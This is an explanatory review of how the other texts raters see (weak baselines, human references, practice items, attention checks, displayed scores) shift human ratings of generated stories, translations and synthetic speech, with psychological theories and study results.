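# How the choice of comparison baselines shifts human ratings of generated text

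## What do people compare a text with when they rate it?

In human evaluation of generated text, people judge what a program has written, such as a translation, a summary, a story or a reply in a conversation. Researchers use these judgments to compare systems and measure progress, and usually treat them as the standard for judging automatic measures. Raters usually see other material alongside the text they are scoring, such as the outputs of other systems, human-written texts, practice items and quality checks. This material is the text's *rating context*. A *baseline* is a system or text that researchers include for comparison with the system of interest.

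Suppose a program writes five-sentence stories, and raters score the same stories for coherence from 1 (worst) to 5 (best) in two separate studies. In the first study, the other stories come from a trigram model, which picks each word based on the previous two and produces near-gibberish. In the second, people wrote the other stories. If the program's stories average 4 in the first study and 3 in the second, it is unclear which score reflects their quality.

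*The Next Chapter* (Xie, Cohn and Lau, 2023) compared GPT-3 with five other story generators on five-sentence stories, and had crowdworkers score human stories in the same way. Stories from BART, a smaller language model used as a baseline, averaged 3.38 for coherence, against 4.43 for GPT-3 and 4.58 for the human stories. To get into the study, workers first had to pass a trial with seven stories, including one by a person and one from a trigram model. When seven of the researchers' colleagues tried the task, they gave the human story 4.5 on average and the trigram story 1.425. The workers who rated BART had therefore already seen a clearly bad story and a clearly good one. BART's 3.38 doesn't show how it would have scored if they hadn't seen the trigram story or the human ones.

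How much the comparison text matters depends on what the score is for. *Repairing the Cracked Foundation* (Gehrmann, Clark and Sellam, 2022), a survey of evaluation practice, distinguishes selecting the best model from characterising how good that model is. If seeing a very bad text alongside the others raises every system's score by half a point, the best system still scores highest, but an average story rating of 4 out of 5 means very little. If it raises some systems' scores more than others, raters' scores can also lead to the wrong system being selected.

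### Rating formats

The 1-to-5 scale is usually called a *Likert scale*. In *The Perils of Using Mechanical Turk to Evaluate Open-Ended Text Generation*, Karpinska, Akoury and Iyyer (2021) reviewed 45 papers from 2018 to 2020, of which 24 used a five-point Likert scale. Nineteen of those labelled only the two ends, for instance "lowest" and "highest", so raters had to decide for themselves which texts to compare against. Other studies describe every point. In *Of Human Criteria and Automatic Metrics* (2022), a study of how to evaluate stories, a 1 for relevance means the story has no relationship with its prompt, and a 5 means it matches exactly.

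Translation researchers tend to use a longer scale. In *direct assessment*, the rater gives each output a score from 0 to 100. In *error span annotation*, the rater first marks the faulty stretches of the text as minor or major errors, then gives the score. In *multidimensional quality metrics* (MQM), the rater also classifies each error by type, and fixed weights convert the errors into a score. *REBEAL* (2026), a study of errors in human reference translations, assigns 25 points to a passage that is no translation at all, 5 to a major error, 1 to a minor error and 0.1 to a minor punctuation error.

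Speech researchers usually report a system's *mean opinion score*. Listeners grade each recording, typically from 1 (bad) to 5 (excellent), and the score is the average of their grades.

In an *absolute rating*, one text gets one score on a fixed scale. In *ranking*, the rater puts several outputs in order. In a *pairwise judgment*, the rater picks the better of two texts and gives no score. For *Illusions of the Gold Standard*, Mei, Hsu and colleagues (2026) read 284 papers from 2024 and 2025 on generating longer texts. They found yes-or-no judgments in 26% of them, pairwise judgments in 22%, Likert scales in 22%, plain numeric scales in 21% and ranking in 3% (a paper can use more than one).

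Absolute rating formats can still involve comparison. Raters can give absolute scores while looking at several outputs for the same input, a layout known as *side-by-side*. Even without that layout, the instructions may ask for a comparison. In *Pearmut*, a paper on software for running translation evaluations, Zouhar and Kocmi (2026) reprint the guidelines they gave their own raters. These define a scale from 0 (nonsense) to 100 (perfect), with descriptions in between, but also tell raters that the relative order of scores matters and that better translations must score higher than worse ones.

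### Who sees which systems

In a *within-subjects* design, each rater sees the outputs of all the systems. This is the usual choice. In *Best practices for the human evaluation of automatically generated text*, van der Lee, Gatt and colleagues (2019) surveyed papers from 2018 and found that every rater saw every example in 83% of the papers that gave the figures. The design is attractive because a harsh rater is harsh to all the systems alike. However, raters judge each system in the context of the others, and their scores can drift with practice or fatigue.

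In a *between-subjects* design each rater sees only one system, without competing outputs, but any difference between the groups of raters gets mixed up with the difference between the systems. Karpinska and colleagues ran an identical task on three different days, with the same 200 human-written stories, the same entry requirements and new workers each time. Average coherence was 4.11, 3.92 and 4.05, and average likability was 3.37, 3.73 and 3.42. Ratings of the same texts in the same format differed by up to 0.36 points on a five-point scale, so a shift of that size in another study may not come from a change of baseline.

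Many evaluations fall between the two designs, because a rater works through an *annotation batch*, the set of items in one task, and may do only a few batches. (Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, calls a batch a HIT.) *Locally Typical Sampling* (2022) tests a method of choosing words from a language model's predictions. Each of its story batches has one prompt, followed in random order by a story from each competing method and the human-written one, so every story appears alongside all its rivals. Other ways of assigning work give less control. Zouhar and Kocmi warn that under one option they offer, drawing items at random from a common pool, a pessimistic rater may happen to see one system more than others. Another option concentrates on the systems leading so far, which saves money but presumably also means that the texts around any given output get better as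 the campaign goes on.

### How a comparison text enters a study

The most obvious comparison is with the output of competing systems. WMT, a yearly conference on machine translation, runs a contest in which research teams submit systems and people rate the results. In 2025 there were 36 teams, but according to the *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (2025), the organisers could afford to have people rate only about 18 systems per language pair, which they chose mainly by automatic score. Choosing this way removes systems at the bottom of the range before raters see their output.

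Outside contests, researchers choose the systems they compare theirs with, and they are free to choose ones that are easy to beat. They may use an older system, as with BART above, or an *ablated* version of their own, with one component removed to find out what it contributes.

Another baseline is the *human reference*, a text that a person wrote for the same input. Some studies have raters score it as if it were another system's output, and *REBEAL* describes WMT's MQM campaigns as doing so. The human reference does not always score highest. In *Contrastive ESA* (Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues, 2026), professional translators scored English-to-Japanese translations shown one at a time, and the human version averaged 75.5 out of 100, behind four of the nine machine systems. The 2026 WMT evaluation also scored a "pseudo-reference", a set of translations meant to stand in for human ones,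 as a participant, as its makers report in *In the Blind* (2026).

Elsewhere the human reference is something the rater reads but does not score. The raters in *Of Human Criteria and Automatic Metrics* got a prompt, a human story and a "subject story", with instructions to score only the last and a note that the two stories might be identical. (The instructions also said "Do not rate 1 everywhere, or we will reject!", which is a piece of rating context in its own right.)

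Raters also see comparison texts in two less obvious places, practice examples and attention checks. Van der Lee and colleagues recommend showing raters a very good and a very bad practice example so that they can settle on how to use the scale. An attention check is often a deliberately damaged text that no careful reader would score highly. Zouhar and Kocmi's software supports both uses and can require that a rater score some translation above an intentionally bad one. In a tutorial, the rater cannot continue until they do so, while in an attention check the software records a pass or failure without telling them.

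Researchers normally leave these items out of the results, with good reason. *REBEAL* omits the errors that the WMT organisers planted on purpose, because they measure the rater's vigilance rather than translation quality. *In the Blind* likewise excludes tutorials and attention checks from its count of 102,060 annotation items. But by the time these items are removed, the rater has already read the damaged text, perhaps with no warning that it was planted, and has gone on to score the next one. The damaged text may affect that next score as a *very weak baseline* (one far worse than every other system in the evaluation) would, even though it doesn't appear in the table of results.

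### Three things called an anchor

The word "anchor" has several easily confused meanings in this literature. Psychologists use it for a number that people see before making an estimate and that pulls the estimate towards it. If a rater can see that somebody else gave the text an 80, that 80 is an anchor in this sense. In this report, *numeric anchoring* means the pull of such a number.

In listening tests, an anchor (always called a *listening-test anchor* below) is a recording of fixed quality that the organisers include among the samples to give listeners a stable low point. It is often the original with its high frequencies filtered out. It is a baseline because, unlike a number, it is something listeners can compare the samples with.

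In pairwise tests, some authors compare all the other systems with a single one, never with each other, and call that one the anchor. The clearer term, used below, is *fixed opponent*. In a fourth usage, the "score anchors" of Zouhar and colleagues are labels that describe bands on the scale, such as "Very Good" for 85 to 100.

### Two routes from baseline to result

A baseline can alter a system's result by changing the scores people give or, when those scores stay the same, by changing what researchers calculate from them.

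The first way a comparison text can shift ratings is by changing the scores that raters give. In the English-to-Japanese study, translations by the lowest-scoring system averaged 58.0 out of 100 when shown alone and 68.7 when shown beside one other translation. Because this comparison changes the layout, it can't show how the quality of the neighbouring translation affects the score. Zouhar and colleagues tested for that effect and reported a very small but consistent bias.

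The second route changes a system's score without changing anyone's judgments. Suppose system A beats B and loses to C in pairwise comparisons, giving it a win rate of 50%. If researchers add a system D that loses every comparison, A's win rate rises to 67%. A system that happens to meet only strong opponents gets a misleadingly low win rate, which is why researchers often replace raw win rates with statistical models that estimate each system's strength from all the comparisons. Absolute ratings can shift in the same way if researchers standardise them, for example by subtracting the batch's average score, because that average includes the baselines' scores.

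If the researchers kept the raw scores, they can undo the second kind of effect by rerunning the analysis without the baseline. They can't undo the first kind by deleting the trigram story from the data, because reading it had already affected the raw scores the workers gave.

### How much papers report

Readers can only allow for these effects if authors describe what their raters saw. Among the 2018 papers that van der Lee and colleagues surveyed, 55% gave the number of participants, but only 12.5% gave other details of the design, such as the order of the items or how the researchers randomised it. Gehrmann and colleagues later checked 66 papers against 29 recommendations that covered more than human evaluation, and found that authors followed them 27% of the time on average.

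Reporting is better on some counts in the newer surveys, though the samples differ too much to establish a precise trend. Of the 284 papers from 2024 and 2025 that Mei and colleagues read, 77% gave the number of raters and 85% the number of texts. About half included the guidelines for raters, and 28% shared the rating interface or its code. More than half met seven or fewer of the survey's 20 criteria, even though Mei and colleagues gave credit for any information at all. Only 6% mentioned filtering the data by attention checks or similar means, so readers usually can't tell whether damaged texts were included.

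Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Who Annotates in NLP?*, used a language model to extract details of 2,667 annotation tasks from papers published between 2018 and 2025. Authors described annotator training, which would include any practice examples, for 18.7% of the tasks. That figure covers every kind of annotation. Throughout the period, authors documented model evaluations less fully than dataset creation.

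Yang, Feldhus and colleagues (2026) analysed 3,334 papers on text generation in *What Are We Measuring in NLG?* and found that the share with human evaluation fell from 51% to 43% between 2020 and 2025, while the share that used language models as judges reached 46%. Researchers increasingly use the remaining human scores to check these judges, so a distortion in those scores can affect more evaluations than it used to.

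None of the 20 criteria that Mei and colleagues applied covers the other texts that raters saw. The closest criterion is about sharing the interface, but a screenshot of a rating form may not show what raters saw before it.

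## Why would a rating depend on the other texts a rater sees?

When only the ends of a rating scale are labelled, the other texts in the task are an obvious guide to what each score means. Psychologists studied this kind of dependence long before anyone rated machine-generated text, mostly with simpler items such as numerals and photographs of faces. They have proposed several explanations, which lead to different predictions about how adding a very weak text affects the other scores.

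### Adaptation level

Harry Helson set out one of the oldest explanations in *Adaptation-level as a basis for a quantitative theory of frames of reference* (1948). People judge a thing by how far it lies above or below a neutral point, called the adaptation level. *Psychophysical research and map reading analysis*, a cartography paper that borrows the theory, describes this point as the pooled effect of everything a person has been exposed to, including the thing they are looking at, its background and whatever they remember.

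In the simplest version, the neutral point is the average quality of the texts shown. Suppose three systems have true qualities of 60, 70 and 80 on a hidden 100-point scale. The neutral point is 70, so the middle system looks neither good nor bad. If researchers add a baseline with a quality of 10, the average drops to 55 and the middle system is now 15 points better than neutral. The other two systems gain the same 15 points, so every score should rise and the gaps between systems should stay the same, unless the best system's score was already at the top of the rating scale and can't rise.

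Because memory counts too, the theory also predicts that one bad text matters less to a rater who has already read thousands of texts. Under the theory, a bad text can still affect ratings when it is no longer on the screen. The trigram story that BART's raters read in their qualifying trial would still have been part of their adaptation level when they rated BART's output.

### Range-frequency theory

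Allen Parducci's range-frequency theory, from the 1960s, replaces the single neutral point with a compromise between two things: where a text falls between the worst and best texts in the set, and where it comes in the rank order. The formula is

J = wR + (1 − w)F

R is the text's position in the range, which is its distance from the worst text divided by the distance between the worst and the best. F is its position in the rank order, which is the number of texts below it divided by the number of other texts. R, F and the judgment J all run from 0 to 1. The weight w sets how much R counts relative to F. Multiplying J by 4 and adding 1 converts it to a score from 1 to 5.

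If w is 0.5, the same three systems, at 60, 70 and 80, score 1, 3 and 5 because they are lowest, halfway and highest on both R and F. Adding the baseline at 10 extends the range to 10 to 80, so R for the system at 60 becomes 50/70, or 0.71. One of the three other texts now ranks below it, so F is 0.33. That makes J 0.52, and the system's score rises from 1 to 3.1. The table gives the other results, including what happens if researchers add a human-written text with a quality of 95.

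| Texts shown | System at 60 | System at 70 | System at 80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The three systems only | 1.0 | 3.0 | 5.0 |
| With a baseline at 10 | 3.1 | 4.05 | 5.0 |
| With a human text at 95 | 1.0 | 2.2 | 3.5 |
| With both | 2.7 | 3.4 | 4.1 |

These scores are hypothetical. They show how the same middling system can score anywhere from 2.2 to 4.05 without any change to its text. They also show where the predictions of range-frequency theory and adaptation level differ. With the very weak baseline, the lower two systems rise but the best one doesn't, and the gap between neighbouring systems shrinks from 2 points to about 0.95. If raters are as inconsistent as before, researchers would need roughly four times as many ratings to detect the smaller gap with the same confidence. A very weak baseline could therefore make most systems look better while making the evaluation less sensitive to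 differences between them.

The quality of the bad baselines and their number affect ratings separately. If the added baseline has a quality of 50 instead of 10, the system at 60 gets 2.3 and the system at 70 gets 3.7. The ranks are the same, but the range is narrower, so scores rise less. If researchers keep the baseline at 10 and add another at 20, the range doesn't change, but the lower two systems now have more texts beneath them and rise to 3.4 and 4.2. A rater who judged only by range (w = 1) would ignore the extra baseline, while one who judged only by rank (w = 0) would give the same scores whether a baseline was poor or unreadable.

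Range-frequency theory has decent evidence outside text. When people rate how large printed numbers are, their ratings depend heavily on which other numbers are in the list, and the pattern fits range-frequency theory better than adaptation-level theory. Printed numbers are unambiguous, so the effect doesn't depend on the material being vague. Researchers who run listening tests describe a related tendency, *range-equalizing bias*, in which raters spread their scores over the whole scale regardless of how much the quality varies.

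The formula assumes that raters take their worst and best cases only from the texts they are shown, which is its weak point when applied to text. Someone who reads English every day already knows what gibberish looks like. If they already reserve the 1 for gibberish, showing them some doesn't widen their range, and the three systems' scores shouldn't move much. Instructions that describe each point of the scale should also limit how much scores move. For the same reason, the 1 given to the system at 60 in the first row of the table is unrealistic.

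It is also unclear whether comparison texts change how good a text seems or only which number the rater picks for it. If only the number changes, a rater who has to choose the better of two texts should choose the same one in any context. *The effect of stimulus frequency and range on category differentiation*, a conference abstract on colour perception, suggests that context can affect more than the labels people assign. Changing how often people saw blue shifted where they drew the boundaries of colour categories, as range-frequency theory predicts. When people judged only how similar colours were, without assigning categories, their judgments also differed depending on whether half or 90% of the colours came from the same category. It is unknown whether the same is true of something as complicated as the coherence of a story.

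### Contrast and assimilation

Both theories imply a *contrast effect*, in which ratings move away from the quality of the surrounding texts, so a text is rated higher when the others are worse. Ratings can also move towards the quality of the surrounding texts, which is called *assimilation*. A very weak baseline would then lower the ratings of the texts shown with it.

Experiments on faces have found both contrast, where a rating moves away from the neighbouring items, and assimilation, where it moves towards them. The layout seems to matter. In *A formal analysis of ratings of physical attractiveness* (1987), Wedell, Parducci and Geiselman found contrast when people rated photographs shown one after another and assimilation when the photographs were shown in pairs. Geiselman, Haight and Kimata had earlier found assimilation in *Context effects on the perceived physical attractiveness of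 faces* (1984). They put an average-looking face between two others that were both attractive, both average or both unattractive. Ratings of the middle face moved towards its neighbours, whether or not the researchers presented the people as connected to each other. In a further experiment, the effect carried over to ratings made several minutes later.

If ratings of text worked like ratings of faces, a very weak baseline would raise the other scores when raters see one text per screen and lower them when raters see the texts side by side. The two may well differ, because people can take in three faces at a glance but have to read texts one at a time, even in a side-by-side layout. Comparing two stories side by side may therefore be closer to seeing faces in sequence than to seeing them in a group photograph.

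Another explanation is that whether assimilation or contrast occurs depends on what the rater pays attention to. Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn (2017) summarise the idea in *Sequence Effects in Crowdsourced Annotations*: a rater starts from the score they gave the previous item and adjusts it, and if they focus on what the two items have in common, the new score ends up too close to the old one. A near-unreadable text has little in common with a fluent one, so it should produce contrast if it has any effect. Text from a slightly worse version of the same system, such as an ablated one, shares most of its wording and style with the full version's text, so it seems more likely to produce assimilation.

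A text could also be so bad that raters stop comparing other texts with it. *Beauty Beyond Compare* (2013) found ordinary contrast with moderate faces: unattractive faces looked worse after attractive ones, and attractive faces looked better after unattractive ones. But in *Attractiveness difference magnitude affected by context, range, and categorization*, widening the gap between the attractive and unattractive faces removed every effect of context. This fits poorly with range-frequency theory, which predicts that a worse baseline has a bigger effect. If the same holds for text, a trigram story, which raters can dismiss as not really a story, would distort scores less than a merely poor system does. However, people in that experiment judged how much more attractive one face was than another, rather than scoring each face on a scale.

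### Joint and separate evaluation

The theories above treat quality as one number, but texts are good in some ways and bad in others, and a comparison text can change which of these a rater takes into account. In *The Evaluability Hypothesis*, Hsee (1996) asked 116 students how much they would pay for second-hand music dictionaries. One dictionary had 10,000 entries and was like new. The other had 20,000 entries and a torn cover. Students who saw both would pay more for the bigger one. Among students who saw only one, those with the like-new dictionary offered more, though the evidence for this difference on its own was weak (p = 0.1). Hsee's explanation is that few people know whether 10,000 entries is a lot until they see a dictionary with 20,000, whereas everybody knows that a torn cover is a defect.

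In another of Hsee's experiments, students offered salaries to candidates for a programming job. One candidate had written 70 programs in the relevant language and had a grade average of 3.0 out of 5. The other had written 10 and had a 4.9. *Preference Reversals Between Joint and Separate Evaluations of Options* (Hsee, Loewenstein and colleagues, 1999) reports that when students saw the candidates together, they offered an average of $33,200 to the experienced candidate and $31,200 to the one with better grades. When students saw them separately, the averages were $26,800 and $32,700. Seeing the candidates together raised the experienced candidate's average offer by $6,400 and lowered the other's by $1,500, which changed who got the higher offer.

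A reader can tell straight away that a summary is grammatical, but may not notice that it leaves out an important point until another summary includes it. A polished but incomplete summary could therefore get a higher rating alone than beside a more complete one. Hsee (1998) found a similar effect with dinnerware. People who saw one set at a time judged 24 intact pieces more favourably than 31 intact pieces plus a few broken ones, even though the larger set included the same 24. The preference reversed when people saw both sets. A long answer with a few visible mistakes might likewise get a lower rating when raters have nothing to compare it with.

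According to this theory, the effect of a very weak baseline depends on what it is weak at and what raters already know. Hsee and colleagues use test scores as an example. People who know nothing about a test rate a 590 and a 610 about the same. People who know the average is 600 rate the 610 as good and the 590 as bad. People who know the worst and best possible scores give graded ratings, but the difference between 590 and 610 looks bigger if scores run from 550 to 650 than if they run from 400 to 800. This last case matches the shrinking gaps in the range-frequency example. But Hsee and colleagues also cite earlier work by Beattie and Baron, who found that changing the range only affected ratings of unfamiliar things.

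Raters are much more familiar with fluency than with, for example, how many of a report's findings a good summary should mention. So an unreadable baseline might barely affect fluency scores, while a fluent baseline that omits half the findings might affect completeness scores quite a lot. I know of no reason to expect evaluations to use baselines that barely affect scores.

Evaluation can also be partly joint and partly separate. Hsee and colleagues point out that someone who evaluates options one at a time may remember an earlier option and compare the next one with it. Showing one text per screen therefore doesn't make evaluation fully separate unless each rater sees texts from only one system. In two of the studies in *Preference Reversals Between Joint and Separate Evaluations With Multiple Alternatives* (2017), adding a third option changed the preference reversal that researchers usually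 find with two.

### Showing raters a number

Raters sometimes see a score as well as a text, which can lead to numeric anchoring, where a displayed number pulls people's judgments toward it (Tversky and Kahneman, 1974). Santhanam, Karduni and Shaikh looked for this effect in ratings of chatbots in *Studying the Effects of Cognitive Biases in Evaluation of Conversational Agents* (2020). They randomly assigned 77 crowdworkers to four groups, and each worker rated 50 sets of replies from three chatbots for readability and coherence, using any number they liked. Two of the groups also saw the reply from the original Reddit conversation, with a score of 100 attached.

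The workers who saw the reply scored 100 gave higher ratings. When both questions were on one screen, the average rating was 72.9 with the scored reply and 58.9 without it. When each question had its own screen, the averages were 69.0 and 61.3. In the one-screen groups, the difference was larger for readability (83.1 against 65.0) than for coherence (62.7 against 52.9).

Santhanam and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the effect of the number from the effect of the reply, because no group saw one without the other. Contrast with a good human reply should make the chatbots look worse, but their scores went up, so either the number outweighed any contrast or the reply itself had an assimilating effect. On an open-ended scale, raters with no example also have to invent their own units, and being told that a reply is a 100 gives them some. Part of the rise may therefore reflect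 a change of units rather than a higher opinion of the chatbots.

A very weak baseline normally comes without a score, so this experiment provides little evidence about its effect. A number might raise ratings by suggesting an answer (anchoring), while a bad text might raise them by making the others look good (contrast). An experimenter could separate the two effects by showing raters a terrible reply labelled 5. Anchoring would lower the other ratings towards 5, while contrast would raise them.

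The scored reply also made workers more consistent with one another in most cases. Santhanam and colleagues measured this with the intraclass correlation, which is close to 1 when raters agree about which texts deserve high and low scores. With both questions on one screen, it rose from 0.74 to 0.92 for readability and from 0.76 to 0.86 for coherence. With one question per screen, it rose from 0.15 to 0.73 for coherence but fell from 0.87 to 0.84 for readability.

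Raters can agree because they share a mistake, so higher agreement doesn't always mean better measurement. There are many good ways to reply to a message on Reddit. If raters start scoring replies by how closely they resemble the one labelled 100, they will agree more, but they will also underrate sensible replies that take the conversation somewhere else. To tell whether the scored reply made the ratings more accurate, researchers would need a separate measure of quality, such as whether people want to continue the conversation.

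Other parts of the task can also shift ratings. In their 2020 opinion paper *This is a Problem, Don't You Agree?*, Schoch, Yang and Ji give the example of asking "How much more fluent is sentence A versus sentence B?", which presupposes that A is more fluent. They also imagine a researcher who unintentionally picks example sentences for the instructions that resemble their own system's output. They call this anchoring, although the raters see a text rather than a number.

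Schoch and colleagues also warn about cues that let raters guess what the researchers hope to find. They cite an experiment in which people preferred a piece of technology more often when they knew the interviewer had made it, even if it was worse. A very weak baseline could plausibly be such a cue, since it shows raters which system is expected to lose. These are arguments and hypothetical cases, not measurements of bias in text evaluation. Schoch and colleagues did measure reporting, and found that only eight of 51 studies with human evaluation gave the wording of the questions.

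### The text that came just before

Education researchers have reported since the 1970s that contrast affects essay marks, so that a middling essay tends to get a higher mark after weak essays than after strong ones. Marking essays is closer to rating generated stories than rating faces is, because markers read a long, self-contained text and grade it.

For translated sentences, though, Mathur and colleagues found a small effect in the other direction. They reanalysed crowdworkers' scores for Spanish-to-English translations from the 2013 WMT contest. Workers scored 100 unconnected sentences in a batch on a 100-point slider, and at least 15 workers did each batch. Ten of the sentences were deliberately degraded translations and ten were human references, so raters met some big jumps in quality. Mathur and colleagues converted each worker's scores to z-scores (how many standard deviations a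 score lies above or below that worker's average) and fitted the model

score = β₀ + β₁ × previous score + β₂ × reference score + noise

The reference score is the average that good workers gave the same translation. β₁ should be zero if the previous item has no influence, positive if a low score tends to follow a low score, as assimilation predicts, and negative if there is contrast. It was 0.030 for good workers, 0.037 for moderate ones and 0.192 for workers whose data failed the quality checks. For a good worker, then, a previous score one standard deviation lower goes with a next score only 0.03 standard deviations lower. β₁ also fell with practice, from 0.044 in the first third of the batch to 0.015 in the last.

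A simpler comparison gave a larger figure. Translations that followed a low-scoring one scored 0.18 standard deviations lower on average than those that followed a high-scoring one. For a rater whose scores have a standard deviation of 20 points, that is 3.6 points on a 100-point scale. When Mathur and colleagues averaged the scores of 15 workers, a difference of 0.12 remained because the workers had all rated the batch in the same order.

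That shared order is a reason to think β₁ understates the effect. If a bad sentence lowered everybody's score for the next one, it also lowered the reference score, which the model treats as correct. The 0.18 has the opposite weakness, because it doesn't adjust for any difference in quality between the two groups of translations. Mood could also explain the result without any comparison between texts, since a rater who feels harsh for five minutes will give several low scores in a row, whatever the texts are like.

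The same paper found negative coefficients in two tasks with two possible answers. For good workers, β₁ was −0.169 when they judged whether one sentence follows from another and −0.567 when they judged which of two events came first. These figures come from a different kind of regression, so their sizes aren't comparable with the translation figures. Contrast could explain the negative coefficients, but so could the gambler's fallacy, in which people who have answered "true" a few times feel that a "false" is due. In a third task, rating the emotions in news headlines, good workers showed no significant effect.

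A very weak baseline could still produce a contrast effect. Mathur and colleagues looked at the effect of the item immediately before, while range-frequency theory is about the whole set. Every worker's batch had the same share of degraded translations, so there was no batch without them to show whether they raised the other scores, and converting to z-scores would have hidden any such rise. A rater could easily be more generous overall because the batch contains some gibberish, but slightly harsher on the sentence that comes straight after it.

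### Damaged sentences in a document

Raters at WMT now usually score sentences as part of a document, which makes the influence of neighbouring text harder to interpret. Knowles and Lo (2024), in *Calibration and context in human evaluation of machine translation*, used the organisers' checks on raters' attention to study this influence. In these checks, a rater scores both a translated document and a copy in which some sentences have been damaged. The other sentences are identical in both versions, so the rater scores each of them twice, with different text around it.

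In the 2022 data, sentences that came before any damage scored almost the same in the original and the copy, averaging 0.26 points higher in the copy across 2,378 pairs of scores. Sentences that came after at least one damaged sentence averaged 1.9 points lower in the copy, across 8,924 pairs. The difference between these averages is statistically significant, but the effect is uneven. The most common change was zero in both groups, and in one example from Knowles and Lo, a sentence fell from 100 to 67 after the damage while later ones moved by a point or less.

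Knowles and Lo found the same pattern in data from 2019 and 2020, but no significant difference between the two groups of sentences in 2021. In the 2022 data, English-to-Japanese was the exception to the pattern, with drops of 0.86 points before the damage and 0.74 after it.

The damaged sentences were extremely bad, with scores clustered near zero, so this is about as close as existing data gets to a very weak text right next to an ordinary one. If simple contrast were at work, the ordinary sentence would score higher. Knowles and Lo considered that possibility but expected scores to fall, and on average they did. One possible explanation is assimilation, in which errors that bad lower the rater's opinion of everything nearby or destroy their trust in the system that supposedly produced the document.

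The raters may instead have been right. A sentence can be a good translation on its own but a bad one in context, because a pronoun no longer refers to anything or a term doesn't match the one used earlier. Knowles and Lo cite work by Voita, Sennrich and Titov on English-to-Russian subtitles, in which 7% of pairs of consecutive sentences were good individually but wrong when read together. If the damage removed the noun that a later "it" referred to, raters who see the context should give the later sentence a lower score.

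Both explanations probably hold to some extent. The translations that Mathur and colleagues studied were unconnected, so a lost pronoun can't explain why low scores followed low scores. The previous item seems to influence a rating even when the sentences don't belong to the same document. But a drop from 100 to 67 looks more like a rater noticing a specific problem than becoming slightly harsher overall. A direct test would put the same damaged sentences in an unrelated document just before the one being scored. If the later scores still fell, coherence couldn't be the reason.

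Which reading is correct makes little difference to the system's score. Knowles and Lo recommend leaving the repeated sentences out of the calculation, because even a fair judgment of them is a judgment of a document that the organisers damaged. Otherwise, a system could lose points because the organisers happened to choose its output for their attention checks.

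## Does a very weak baseline raise the scores of the other systems?

The attention checks at WMT show how raters score a sentence that follows a damaged one, but not whether they are more generous over a whole task because part of it is terrible. To find that out, researchers would need two groups to rate the same texts, with a near-unreadable system included for only one group. Such experiments would be cheap to run, but they are hard to find for stories, dialogue, summaries, simplified text or translations. The closest controlled evidence comes from synthetic speech.

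*Delete, Retrieve, Generate* (2018) reports that crowdworkers' ratings were largely relative to the other sentences in the task and to the examples in the instructions. The paper's system rewrites a sentence to change an attribute, such as sentiment, while keeping the rest of the content. Crowdworkers saw every system's output for the same source sentence and scored each one from 1 to 5 on grammar, match to the target attribute and preservation of content. The paper concludes that all the systems' outputs should be rated in one batch and that results from different datasets aren't directly comparable. The remark about relative ratings comes from the researchers' experience, and the paper gives no figures for how far scores moved.

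The same researchers counted an output as successful if it got a 4 or 5 on all three criteria, and a threshold like that can turn a small shift in scores into a large change in the success rate. Suppose 40 of 100 outputs fail only because workers gave them a 3 for grammar. If a very weak baseline leads workers to give those 40 a 4 instead, the average grammar score rises by 0.4 points, but the success rate rises by 40 percentage points.

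Some evaluations already have most of what is needed to test whether a very weak baseline raises other scores. In *SRS-Stories* (2025), a paper on generating stories for language learners, each annotator rated eleven stories, one of which was an attention check. The researchers had reordered its paragraphs, added obvious grammatical errors and removed all the words the learner was meant to be studying. They rejected annotators who scored it above 3 on these aspects, so everyone whose ratings counted had read one very bad story and recognised it as bad. We don't know whether this raised the scores of the other ten stories. Researchers could get a rough answer by putting the broken story at a random place in the list and preventing annotators from changing earlier answers. They could then compare the scores for a story at the same point in the task between people who had already read the broken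 one and people who hadn't.

### Removing weak systems from a speech test

Cooper and Yamagishi (2023), in *Investigating Range-Equalizing Bias in Mean Opinion Score Ratings of Synthesized Speech*, tested the reverse case by removing weak systems. They started from the ratings in *How do Voices from Past Speech Synthesis Challenges Compare Today?* (2021), a listening test on 187 systems from more than a decade of research. These were text-to-speech programs, voice converters (which make one person's speech sound like another's) and some recordings of natural speech. Each of the 304 listeners heard one sample from every system and rated it from 1 to 5.

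For the new tests, Cooper and Yamagishi sorted the systems by their original scores and kept the top 93, then the top 46, 23 and 11. They recruited 200 new listeners, each of whom took part in only one test. Listeners in the smaller tests heard more samples from each system, so everyone rated roughly the same number of recordings, between 176 and 186. The recordings came from the original test.

| Systems in the test | Listeners | Ratings per system | Largest drop from an original score | Significant differences among the top 11 | Rank correlation with the original test (top 11) |
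|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 187 (original) | 304 | 304 | – | 2 | – |
| 93 | 64 | 128 | 1.05 | 11 | .83 |
| 46 | 64 | 256 | 1.11 | 17 | .68 |
| 23 | 48 | 384 | 0.89 | 25 | .63 |
| 11 | 24 | 384 | 1.28 | 25 | .31 |

Scores fell most for the systems that ranked low in each new test. The drop of 1.28 points was for a system from 2011 that came last among the 11. The best systems' scores barely changed, and a few rose. The largest rise was 0.15 points, for recordings of a professional audiobook reader. This fits range-frequency theory better than adaptation-level theory, which predicts a similar fall for every system.

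In the original test, nobody gave a 1 to any sample from the top 11 systems. Listeners who heard only those 11 gave many 1s. They had no recordings from a truly bad system, so they gave the lowest grade to the worst recordings from the good ones, an effect called range-equalizing bias.

The effect wasn't complete, though. Listeners in the smaller tests still chose high grades more often than low ones, and this imbalance grew as the remaining systems got better. Cooper and Yamagishi take this as a sign that people keep some sense of absolute quality, since listeners who only compared the recordings with each other would have less reason to favour high grades. The argument is reasonable but not conclusive, because five of the 11 "systems" were natural speech, and a set with that many excellent items could produce a lot of high grades even from listeners who only made comparisons.

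Removing weak systems also made it easier to tell the good ones apart. Eleven systems make 55 pairs, and only two of those pairs differed significantly in the original test, compared with 25 in the two smallest tests. More ratings per system can't be the whole reason, because 11 pairs differed significantly in the 93-system test, which had less than half as many ratings of each system as the original. The correction for multiple comparisons could account for part of the rise. Researchers who make many comparisons demand stronger evidence for each one, and Cooper and Yamagishi don't specify whether they corrected for the 55 pairs or for every pair in the test (17,391 in the original). If they corrected for every pair, smaller tests would yield more significant differences even if listeners hadn't changed how they used the scale.

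The rank correlation of .31 is low, since a value of 1 would mean that the top 11 systems kept their order and 0 that the new order was unrelated to the old one. But the original test found only two significant differences among these systems, so it had hardly established an order. Both of those pairs kept their order in the new tests, so the systems that swapped places were ones that the original listeners hadn't reliably distinguished.

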